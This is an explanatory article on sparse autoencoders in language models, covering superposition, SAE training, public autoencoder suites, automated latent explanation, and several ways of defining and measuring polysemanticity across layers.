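# Polysemantic latents in sparse autoencoders, and whether their explanations grow more complex with layer depth

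## Sparse autoencoders and how their latents are explained

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, with a few active units, called latents, from a much longer fixed list. In a language model, each latent would ideally stand for one concept, such as legal clauses or the word "foot", and another language model could then write a short explanation of when it is active. But many latents are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated things. Researchers disagree about whether explanations become more complex, more abstract or less accurate from a model's early layers to its late ones.

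### Layers, neurons and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind today's chat assistants, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it twice. One addition comes from the attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and the other from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the update, which in slightly simplified form is

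h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the outputs of that layer's attention module and MLP. Since layers only ever add, the stream late in the network equals the original token embedding plus everything that all the layers so far have contributed. A late vector can therefore still carry plain information about which token it belongs to, alongside whatever the later layers have worked out.

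A neuron is a single number inside an MLP, and most neurons track more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect each axis of the residual stream to track one thing, because no operation there treats the individual axes as special.

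The leading account of such neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps somewhat with the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training a small network to pass five input features, of unequal importance, through two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

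Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. When only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, a reading along either neighbour gives 0.31, and a reading along either of the two far directions gives −0.81. The 0.31 is interference, which makes concepts 2 and 5 look slightly present when they are absent. If concepts 1 and 3 occur together, each at strength 1, their sum is the same vector that concept 2 alone produces at strength 0.62, so the two cases can't be told apart. Overlapping storage therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Spaces with more dimensions have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

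Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. It also cannot be the only source of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly for A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

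### The autoencoder's equations

If concepts are directions and only a few are present at once, then it should be possible to recover the directions by looking for a long list of vectors, a few of which suffice to rebuild any given activation. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps. Write x for the activation vector at one token, with n numbers in it. In the form that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use, with shorter symbols, the steps are

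encoder: f = σ(E x + b)

decoder: x̂ = D f + c

The matrix E has M rows, with M much larger than n, so f contains M numbers, one per latent. The activation function σ sets most of them to zero. The matrix D has one column per latent, which is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active. The offsets b and c are constants. Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latent" because "feature" had come to mean both these learned units and the concepts the language model supposedly contains, and it is uncertain whether the two coincide.

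In the original recipe, which Bricken and colleagues followed, training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds λ for every unit of activation. Training could lower this penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the columns of D to compensate, which wouldn't make the activations any sparser. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1.

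Versions of the method differ mainly in σ, as the pentagon example illustrates. Suppose an autoencoder has five latents whose encoder rows are the five directions. If only concept 1 is present, the readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81.

- ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The two neighbours survive unless an offset of −0.31 removes them, and that offset also lowers the correct latent to 0.69.
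- TopK keeps the k largest values at each token and zeroes the rest; with k = 1 only the correct latent remains, at full strength.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, k per token on average, so one token may have more active latents than another.
- JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise outputs zero. A threshold of 0.4 would do here.

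The newer activation functions became popular partly because the L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which reduces the activations of latents that should be strongly active. TopK needs no penalty, and Lieberum and colleagues train their JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on how many latents are active rather than on how strongly they activate.

Width is M, the total number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser autoencoder. One measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the squared error by the squared error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. A more demanding measure is delta loss, the increase in the language model's next-token prediction loss when researchers replace x with x̂ inside the running model. *Llama Scope*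 (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports a delta loss of 0.162 for one of its wide autoencoders at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also reports "explained variance", but its formula divides by the squared length of x instead of the spread of x around its average, so these figures are not one minus the fraction of variance unexplained.

At a given width, a lower L0 generally reduces accuracy, while a larger width recovers some of it. It is less clear what the additional latents represent. In a wide autoencoder, He and colleagues found a latent that was active only on Brexit, while the closest match in the narrow one covered historical movements in general. That looks like a gain, but Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that wide autoencoders use part of their capacity for frequent combinations of concepts that the narrow ones already represented. They add that researchers have no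 agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality.

### The public suites

Training an autoencoder for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so most comparisons between layers use a few sets of autoencoders that others have released.

The oldest of these autoencoder sets covers GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 12-layer model from 2019. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists the set under Joseph Bloom's name, dated February 2024. According to his notes in *GPT2 Small SAEs*, he trained 12 autoencoders on the residual stream for 300 million tokens each, with the L1 penalty and 32 latents for each of the stream's 768 dimensions. OpenAI added a separate set for the same model in June 2024.

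Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, is much larger, with more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting the several sparsity levels at each site. They cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of the 2B and 9B models, and at a few layers of the 27B model. Training used 4 to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder. Llama Scope, from Fudan University and partners, has 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths. Its developers trained them with TopK at k = 50, then converted them to JumpReLU, so 50 became the average number of active latents per token rather than a fixed number.

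| Suite | Language model | Layers | Widths available at every layer (residual stream) | Activation function | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (Bloom) | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 24,576 | ReLU with L1 penalty | follows from λ |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 26 | about 16,000 and 65,000 | JumpReLU | several per layer |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 42 | about 16,000 and 131,000 | JumpReLU | several per layer |
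| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK, then JumpReLU | about 50 |

A newer set, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

The differences in the table affect comparisons between layers. With Gemma Scope, a researcher has to pick one of several L0 values at each layer. Llama Scope's L0 is about the same at every layer, although a single value may not suit every layer equally well. Neuronpedia lists a context length of 128 tokens for the GPT-2 Small set, while Llama Scope used documents of up to 1,024 tokens. An autoencoder trained on only 128 tokens at a time is unlikely to form latents for things that unfold over several paragraphs. Layer numbers are also not comparable between models. Layer 12, counting from zero, is the midpoint of Gemma 2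 2B but does not exist in GPT-2 Small, so comparisons across models use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a share of the total.

### From activating texts to a scored explanation

A trained autoencoder provides numbers and directions but doesn't name its latents. Each layer can have tens of thousands of them, too many to name by hand, so researchers use language models to explain them. The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain neurons before anyone applied the idea to latents at scale. In an announcement under the same title, OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 and called the explanations imperfect. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open, three-step version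 for latents that much later work uses.

The pipeline first collects texts that activate each latent. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of the RedPajama-v2 corpus through the language model in windows of 256 tokens and recorded where each latent was active. The choice of corpus affects which latents can be studied. Averaged over layers, 30 percent of the latents in the 131,000-wide Gemma 2 9B autoencoders were active at most 200 times in this sample, and 15 percent were never active. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1 percent were never active.

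A language model, called the explainer, then writes the explanation. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and gave it 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each latent, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. For one latent, the excerpts included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer described the activating tokens as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. They estimated the cost at 200 dollars per million latents.

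The explainer's output depends heavily on which excerpts it receives. If it gets only the texts that activate the latent most, it tends to write a short, specific explanation that misses weaker activations. Sampling from every activation level gives an explanation that covers more but can be too broad to identify anything specific. The same latent can therefore get a narrow or broad explanation because of a sampling setting that has nothing to do with the language model. A 32-token excerpt also cannot show a pattern that spans a page, and Paulo and colleagues left such latents for later work.

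The third step scores the explanation. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the neuron by predicting its activation at each token from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. This is slow, and Paulo and colleagues think the main test should instead be whether an explanation separates the few texts that activate a latent from the rest, since a latent is inactive on nearly all text. In their detection score, a second model reads the explanation and a set of texts and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in each text. Fuzzing applies the same test to tokens: the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the latent.

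Suppose the judge receives 14 texts for the "return or reversal" latent, 7 activating and 7 not. It recognises 5 of the activating texts and correctly rejects 6 of the others. That makes 11 correct judgements out of 14, a detection score of 0.79, where guessing would average 0.50. The 2 missed texts suggest that the explanation is too narrow, and the 1 wrongly accepted text suggests that it is too loose. A judge flipping a coin would get 11 or more right about 3 percent of the time. With so few texts, the standard error is around 11 percentage points, so latents scoring 0.79 and 0.71 are indistinguishable. Comparing layers therefore requires averaging scores over many latents.

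Comparing detection and fuzzing scores can reveal explanations that name the right tokens but neglect their context. For example, if a latent is active only when the word "return" concerns investments, the explanation "the word return" may score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Neither test works well for some latents, because they relate more to the model's upcoming output than to its input. Paulo and colleagues describe one at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. No simple description of the input fits it, and its detection score is 0.6. For such latents, they devised a separate score based on how intervening on the latent changes the model's output.

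Two papers raise more serious doubts about the whole procedure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the highest-confidence GPT-4 explanations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) challenges the metrics themselves, as its title indicates.

Even a trustworthy score would not show whether a latent is polysemantic. The explanation "academic citations or Korean text" could score very well for a latent that is active on exactly those two things, although that latent is polysemantic. A low score might mean that the latent has no unifying rule, or that the explainer failed to put the rule into words. Whether a given latent is polysemantic is also a separate question from whether accurate descriptions of latents have to change with layer depth, and each question needs its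 own evidence.

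## What makes a latent polysemantic

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) give the usual definition: polysemantic units "respond to multiple unrelated concepts", while a monosemantic unit responds selectively to a single coherent concept. This is easy enough to apply to a neuron that fires on HTTP requests and Korean text, but harder to apply to latents, because many of them respond to things that are related in one way and unrelated in another.

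Any set of texts can be given a single name, even if the texts are unrelated. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) identifies concepts with natural-language descriptions, and "academic citations or Korean text" is such a description. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats concepts as sets of data points, so that "mammal" lies inside "animal", and citations and Korean texts together also form a set. Neither definition rules out mixtures by itself, so whether a latent is polysemantic depends on which texts count as unrelated.

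One way to decide whether kinds of text are related is to show someone only some of the texts and check whether the rule they learn predicts the rest. Suppose a latent is active on texts about cats, sparrows and trout. Someone who had seen only the cats and sparrows could guess "animals" and would correctly expect the trout. But someone who had seen only the academic citations would have no reason to expect Korean. The answer still depends on who is guessing and how they sort the texts into kinds, but the test excludes descriptions that are just lists joined by "or".

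### Theme, direction and effect

Researchers use at least three standards for calling a latent polysemantic, often without saying which. The most common is whether a person or a language model can find a theme in the texts that activate the latent. This standard is easy to apply and fits the explanation pipeline, which starts from the same texts. But the result depends on the reader's knowledge, since a list of drugs for the same disease looks random to someone who has never heard of them. The standard also leaves out the latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that promotes words about reputation, which would look polysemantic by this standard although its effect is easy to state.

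By another standard, whether a latent is polysemantic depends on how the language model stores concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a polysemantic dimension as roughly a linear combination of several natural concepts. If a model has one direction for Korean and another for citations, then a latent whose decoder direction lies between them is polysemantic, however a reader interprets the texts. Researchers can check this in simulated data, where they choose the concepts. For example, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) defines polysemanticity by how the encoder and decoder line up with known concepts. In a real language model, the true directions are unknown, and researchers train autoencoders to find them. They therefore need a substitute for the true directions, such as a labelled dataset or a second autoencoder.

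Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour will care more about whether a latent has several separable effects. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) considers steering, which means activating a latent artificially to push the model towards some behaviour. If the latent conflates two concepts, steering with it encourages the wanted behaviour but also changes the output in unrelated contexts. A latent always adds a multiple of the same decoder direction, so its effects can only separate in later layers, which respond to different parts of that direction or respond differently depending on context. Testing for separable effects requires intervening on the running model, which takes more work than reading texts.

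### Words with several meanings

These standards give different results for a latent that fires on the word "bank" in both its financial and its riverside sense. Linguists call a word's having multiple meanings polysemy. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that polysemy inflates estimates of polysemanticity, because the standard measures count two unrelated meanings without accounting for the shared word.

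Their main experiment is on MLP neurons. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a corpus in which people have marked the dictionary sense of each word, and chose two distant senses of each word, with about ten sentences per sense. They then compared the neurons' activations at the chosen word for four kinds of sentence pair:

- the same word in the same sense
- the same word in different senses
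- different words with the same sense
- unrelated words

If neurons tracked meaning more than spelling, synonyms would produce more similar activations than the two senses of "bank". The opposite happened in all nine models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for one word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. They summarise the comparison in a lexical contribution ratio:

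R = (same word, different sense − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words)

R is above zero when a shared word adds more similarity than a shared meaning. For Llama 2 70B it is 0.45.

When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to these sentences, about 57 percent of the activating pairs for the flagged neurons shared a word form. That figure covers only words with several meanings, so it doesn't estimate how much researchers have overcounted polysemanticity in general. Correcting the scores for word form removed the flag from only about 10 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, averaged over layers. Ait Hou and Hwa consider that a conservative lower bound.

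They then looked at OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, at five layers and two widths. They counted a latent as active for a word if it fired on more than 30 percent of the sentences for at least one of the word's senses. They called an active latent "sense-blind" if it fired for both senses and its average activations for them were less than half a standard deviation apart. In the autoencoders with about 32,000 latents, between 18 and 34 latents were active for an average word, depending on the layer, and 18 to 32 percent of them were sense-blind. With four times as many latents, the range was 22 to 33 percent, and the share rose at four of the five layers. For Pythia-410M, another small language model, the range was 19 to 36 percent.

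The percentages are shares of the latents active on a given word, so they don't show that a fifth to a third of all latents are polysemantic. A latent can be sense-blind without being polysemantic, as a latent for plural nouns would be if it fired on "banks" in either sense. Classifying individual latents is also noisy. With ten sentences per sense, the standard error on the gap between the averages is about 0.45 standard deviations, nearly as large as the threshold.

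Ait Hou and Hwa's most striking example is a latent at layer 8 that is sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Neuronpedia labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", yet it fires on 47.5 percent of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes lexical form. But a latent that fires this often can't be identifying any particular word, so it is better evidence that automatic labels can be badly wrong than that autoencoders learn word detectors.

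People disagree about whether a latent that fires on the string "bank" and on little else is polysemantic. The hold-back test shows why, since a rule about spelling carries over from the river texts to the finance texts but a rule about meaning does not. Ait Hou and Hwa call such latents monosemantic for a word form rather than for a concept, and they accept that these latents probably represent the word before the model has worked out its sense. It makes more sense to call the latent monosemantic, because which word is present is real information in the residual stream and "the word bank" is a short and accurate rule. To establish this for a given latent, researchers need to check that it fires on every sense of the word and that it rarely fires on other words. The sense-blind count checks only the first condition.

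The latent would still be an imprecise way to change what the model does with one of the meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa tested something similar on neurons. They used an editing method called ROME to change the model's predictions for one sense of a word and measured the damage to the other. Restricting the edits to neurons that distinguish the senses raised selectivity from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically reliable difference.

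### Weak and strong activation

A latent might also mean one thing when it is weakly active and another when it is strongly active. The most detailed examples so far are of neurons. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran labelled texts through several language models and plotted each neuron's activations separately for each label. The activations for one label usually formed a bell curve. For the neurons most strongly associated with a label, the curves for different labels overlapped little. In GPT-2, the curves overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

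Haider and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama-3.2-3B that responds mainly to technology news. The example texts near the middle of its activation range are about microprocessors. Those near the top lean towards business and include an item on Wi-Fi subscription plans, while one near the bottom is about genetically altered marathon runners. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that different concepts occupy different ranges. The examples could also lie on a single scale from gadgets to commerce, and three texts at each point are too few to tell.

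Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, extended the idea to latents, mainly using the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. They argue that a unit that fires for several concepts, but with clearly distinct activation distributions, "may still be considered monosemantic". Their separability score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On news topics, it averaged 0.37 for the model's own neurons, 0.65 for latents in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, and 0.71 in one with about 65,000. Part of that gain may be automatic, because a latent scores 1 whenever all its activations come from one topic, and this happens easily if it rarely fires.

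Their intervention results are more convincing. They tried to remove one concept from the model while keeping the others, and compared intervening on latents with intervening on the model's own neurons. When they switched the selected units off completely, latents did better in 19 of 40 comparisons, which is no better than chance. When they instead reduced each activation according to how typical its strength was of the target concept, latents did better in 38 of 40. So the strength of a latent's activation carries usable information about which concept is present.

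That still seems a poor reason to call the latent monosemantic. A latent could activate at strength 1 for Korean text and at strength 5 for academic citations. The two distributions would never overlap, so the latent would get a perfect separability score, even though no rule connects Korean text to citations. In the reconstruction, the latent would add its decoder direction scaled by 1 for Korean text and by 5 for citations, as if Korean text were a weak form of citation. Later layers could tell the two apart only by reacting to the strength.

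A latent that activates at 1 for "warm" and at 5 for "scorching" is different, because both words lie on one scale of heat. A single rule covers the whole range, and the activation strength reflects where the text falls on that scale. Weak activations can also be interference, as in the pentagon example, and removing those wouldn't change what the latent represents.

### Latents made of parts

Even a latent with an obvious theme may not be a basic unit of the model. Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down into simpler interpretable parts. They trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 Small SAE. The meta-SAE had to reconstruct each direction using about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents".

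For a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein, the meta-latents were scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test such decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20 percent. The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong options were random latents and a rough match of topic would often be enough. The meta-latents also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions.

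Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few active latents, which explains why latents would combine concepts in this way. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, whereas an autoencoder with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one and is therefore sparser. Similarly, texts about Einstein are nearly always about a famous scientist, so using a single latent that adds all the usual associations is sparser than using several separate ones.

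A latent for blue squares is made of parts, but it fires only when blue *and* square are both present. A polysemantic latent fires on citations *or* on Korean. The combination makes the first latent narrower than either of its parts, while the mixture makes the second broader. Yet their decoder directions can look exactly the same. Let u and v be two perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose each latent has the decoder direction

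d = (u + v) / √2

For the blue square, the activation vector is u + v, and the latent reconstructs it perfectly at strength 1.41. For the polysemantic latent, only one concept is present at a time, say u. The latent's closest reconstruction, at strength 0.71, is ½u + ½v, which leaves out half of u and adds half of v, which is absent. The second autoencoder receives only d, so it can't distinguish these two latents, and researchers need the activating texts to do so.

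The Einstein latent is therefore monosemantic without being atomic. The research organisation EleutherAI takes the lack of atomic latents as a sign that the units autoencoders find are somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues support this with their finding that the meta-latents resemble the latents of a much smaller autoencoder trained directly on the same activations. How finely an autoencoder divides concepts seems to depend partly on its width, and neither "Einstein" nor "scientist" is clearly the right unit.

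Levinson sets a stricter standard: a latent should represent one coherent concept, drawn from a single subspace of the model's representations. To encourage this, he trains both autoencoders together and penalises each latent of the first by

p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

where d̂ is the second autoencoder's reconstruction of the decoder direction d, and σ² controls how close the two must be to incur much of a penalty. The penalty is near 1 for a direction that is easy to rebuild from shared parts and near 0 for one that isn't.

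Levinson tested the method on one layer each of GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2 9B, a little past the midpoint of each model. In Gemma, an ordinary autoencoder had one latent for "cookies" in both baking and web browsing, while the new one had a latent for baking and two for web privacy. In GPT-2 Large, the method separated "too hot" from "me too". These examples differ from the Einstein case because no single mention of cookies is about both biscuits and tracking files. Levinson treats both kinds of case as blending, although he grants that Einstein may warrant his own latent.

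His results also show that a merged latent can get a high explanation score. On his version of fuzzing, scores run from −1 to +1, with 0 for chance. The merged latent for "too" scored 0.73, higher than either of the latents that replaced it (0.68 and 0.17), even though its explanation mentions only the sense of excess. Across the whole autoencoder, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6 percent of matched latents improved. Reconstruction became slightly worse, with the first autoencoder now raising the language model's loss by 3.1 percent instead of 2.5.

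### Broad concepts and bad labels

Some latents look polysemantic only because the available labels are too narrow. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) discusses this problem for annotated attributes such as "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". If researchers match each attribute to exactly one latent, the same latent may be chosen for all three and seem polysemantic, even though it could simply represent "yellow". Allowing several latents per attribute can avoid this, because other latents can represent the body part.

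A poor explanation can also make a latent seem polysemantic. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent that identifies examples about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, so a random example about Italy activates it more than a random other example about 99 percent of the time. GPT-4o explained the latent as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who trusted that explanation would mistake the Italian examples for a second, unrelated concept.

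The paper counts the explanation as incorrect, and it probably is. But an AUC on one dataset doesn't show what else activates the latent. If the latent also fires on researchers with no connection to Italy, the explanation is half right and the latent is polysemantic. One can find out by sampling activating texts from a general corpus, at every activation strength, and trying to write a better explanation. If "things to do with Italy" covers them, the latent isn't polysemantic.

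The table sorts these cases by standard. The middle column is the least certain, because it concerns directions that nobody has identified independently.

| What activates the latent | Is there a common theme? | Does it mix the model's directions? | Does it have separable effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic citations and Korean text | No: polysemantic | Yes, if the model stores them separately | Yes: steering would promote both |
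| "Bank" in every sense | Yes: one word | No, if the model has a direction for the word itself | Yes, for anyone targeting one sense |
| Korean when weak, citations when strong | No: polysemantic | Yes, if the model stores them separately | Yes, but only by strength |
| "Warm" when weak, "scorching" when strong | Yes: a scale of heat | Probably not | No: one effect of varying size |
| Albert Einstein | Yes: one person | Yes: monosemantic but not atomic | Yes, though the effects usually belong together |
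| Italy, with the wrong explanation | Yes, if nothing else activates it | Probably not | Unknown |
| Varied texts that lead to words about reputation | None that is easy to see | Unknown | Probably not: one clear effect |

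## Ways of measuring polysemanticity

Researchers measure polysemanticity by turning one of these standards into a number. The same latent can appear monosemantic on one measure and polysemantic on another.

### When the concepts are known

In the simulations of *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, every activation vector is the sum of the directions of whichever concepts are present. The paper scores a set of M latents by

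P = (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ²)

where cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between latent i and concept j. A latent that points exactly along one concept contributes 0. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each and contributes 0.5, and an equal mix of three contributes 0.67. The formula works for encoder rows as well as for decoder directions.

Like the meta-SAE, P uses only directions, so it can't distinguish a combination such as "blue square" from a mixture such as citations and Korean text. The mixed latents in the paper's worked cases are combinations, so they are monosemantic but not atomic. P also depends on which concepts are on the list. If researchers added "Albert Einstein" to the list with its own direction, P for a latent pointing that way would drop to 0 without any change to the autoencoder.

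The paper then relates P to the two quantities that training already balances, L0 (the "rate") and squared reconstruction error (the "distortion"). R\*(D₀, P₀) is the lowest L0 that any autoencoder of a given class can reach with error at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀. The paper proves that lowering P₀ can never lower R\*, because every autoencoder that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. The same holds for the lowest error at a fixed L0.

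This argument would work for a limit on any other property of an autoencoder, and it leaves open whether monosemanticity costs anything at all. To find the size of the cost, the paper assumes that the concept directions are perpendicular and that each concept is either fully present or absent. A monosemantic autoencoder then has two options for each concept in a sample. It can spend one active latent on the concept, or leave it out and add 1 to the squared error. On average, therefore,

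L0 + error = number of concepts present

If samples contain 3 concepts on average and the error must be at most 0.5, a monosemantic autoencoder needs an L0 of at least 2.5. An autoencoder whose latents combine concepts can have a lower L0.

Suppose an autoencoder has only two latents, both of which may be active at once, to represent three concepts, A, B and C. If the latents are monosemantic, one concept has to be left out, say A. The autoencoder could instead use one latent for C and another that adds A and B together whenever both are present. This lowers the error when A and B occur together, because A is now reconstructed, and raises it when B occurs without A. The average error is therefore lower exactly when A accompanies B more than half the time. If 30 percent of samples contain both and 10 percent contain B without A, the average error falls by 0.2.

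According to the paper, the advantage of a joint latent depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Suppose A, B and C occur independently, each in 80 percent of samples. The monosemantic version has an error of 0.80 and an L0 of 1.60. The version with the joint latent is better on both measures, with an error of 0.32 and an L0 of 1.44. For independent concepts, however, the joint latent helps only if each concept is present more than half the time, and most concepts in text are far rarer. In a language model, joint latents should therefore mainly form for concepts that tend to occur together, such as Einstein and physics.

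Two simulations fit this account. In one, a three-latent autoencoder started out nearly monosemantic on four concepts, each present 20 percent of the time. Training rotated its latents into mixtures of concepts, which brought the error lower than any monosemantic version could reach at the same L0. In the other, with 20 concepts in six dimensions, penalizing polysemanticity during training raised L0, the error, or both. The paper concludes that polysemanticity is as much a problem of the data as of the training method. However, its small cases all have fewer latents than concepts, and nobody knows whether a public autoencoder with 65,000 latents does too.

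### Testing the substitutes

Calculating P requires a list of true directions, which nobody has for a real language model. The same paper proposes that any substitute should at least obey the trade-off, meaning that the lowest value it can reach should not rise as the limits on L0 and error become looser. To check this, the paper finds every pair in a collection of trained autoencoders in which one is at least as good as the other on both L0 and error, and better on at least one. The better autoencoder should score as at least as polysemantic as the other. The violation rate V is the share of pairs in which the substitute gives the opposite order, so 0 is ideal and a random number would score 0.5. A rank correlation, ρ, measures the same trend across the whole collection, and its ideal value is +1.

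The paper applied both checks to nine measures from SAEBench, a public benchmark suite, using its published results for autoencoders trained on Gemma. For TopK autoencoders, the worst measure was AutoInterp, in which a language model judges explanations, with a V of 0.89 and a ρ of −0.68. The best was sparse probing, which checks whether a few latents are enough to identify a labelled concept, but its V was 0.35 and its ρ only 0.19. Measures of splitting and absorption were slightly better than chance, with V at 0.44 and 0.48 respectively. Splitting occurs when several latents divide one concept between them, and absorption when a general latent fails to activate in some of its cases because a more specific latent activates instead. For ReLU autoencoders, AutoInterp's V rose to 0.99, and only splitting stayed below 0.5.

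These figures are weaker evidence against explanation scores than they look, because V requires more than the theorem guarantees. The theorem concerns the best possible autoencoder under given limits, which training doesn't necessarily find. One autoencoder could be sparser, more accurate and less polysemantic than another because its training went better. At a fixed width, a lower L0 also usually means a higher error, so if one autoencoder in a pair is better on both, the two often differ in width or training method. AutoInterp's 0.89 could therefore mean that explanation scores fail to track polysemanticity, or that the autoencoders with better reconstructions really are less polysemantic. The paper presents its criterion as necessary but not sufficient for a valid measure, but it isn't strictly necessary for individual trained autoencoders either.

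### Clustering the activating texts

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a measure that requires neither true directions nor labelled data. PRISM, short for Polysemantic Feature Identification and Scoring Method, is an extension of the usual explanation pipeline that writes five labels for each unit instead of one:

1. Run excerpts of 512 tokens from C4, a large web corpus, through the language model. Average the unit's activation over each excerpt and sample 1,000 excerpts from the top one percent.
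2. Convert each excerpt into a vector with a text-embedding model, and sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and have it write a label for their common pattern.
4. Convert the five labels into vectors s₁ to s₅ and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs.

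The score is

S = (1/10) Σ cos(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over the pairs with i < j

and a low value indicates a polysemantic unit. Suppose two labels on the same theme have a cosine of 0.8 and two unrelated labels have a cosine of 0.2. The score then depends only on how the five labels divide into themes.

| How the five labels divide | Similar pairs | Unrelated pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theme | 10 | 0 | 0.80 |
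| Four labels on one theme, one on another | 6 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Three labels on one theme, two on another | 4 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Five unrelated themes | 0 | 10 | 0.20 |

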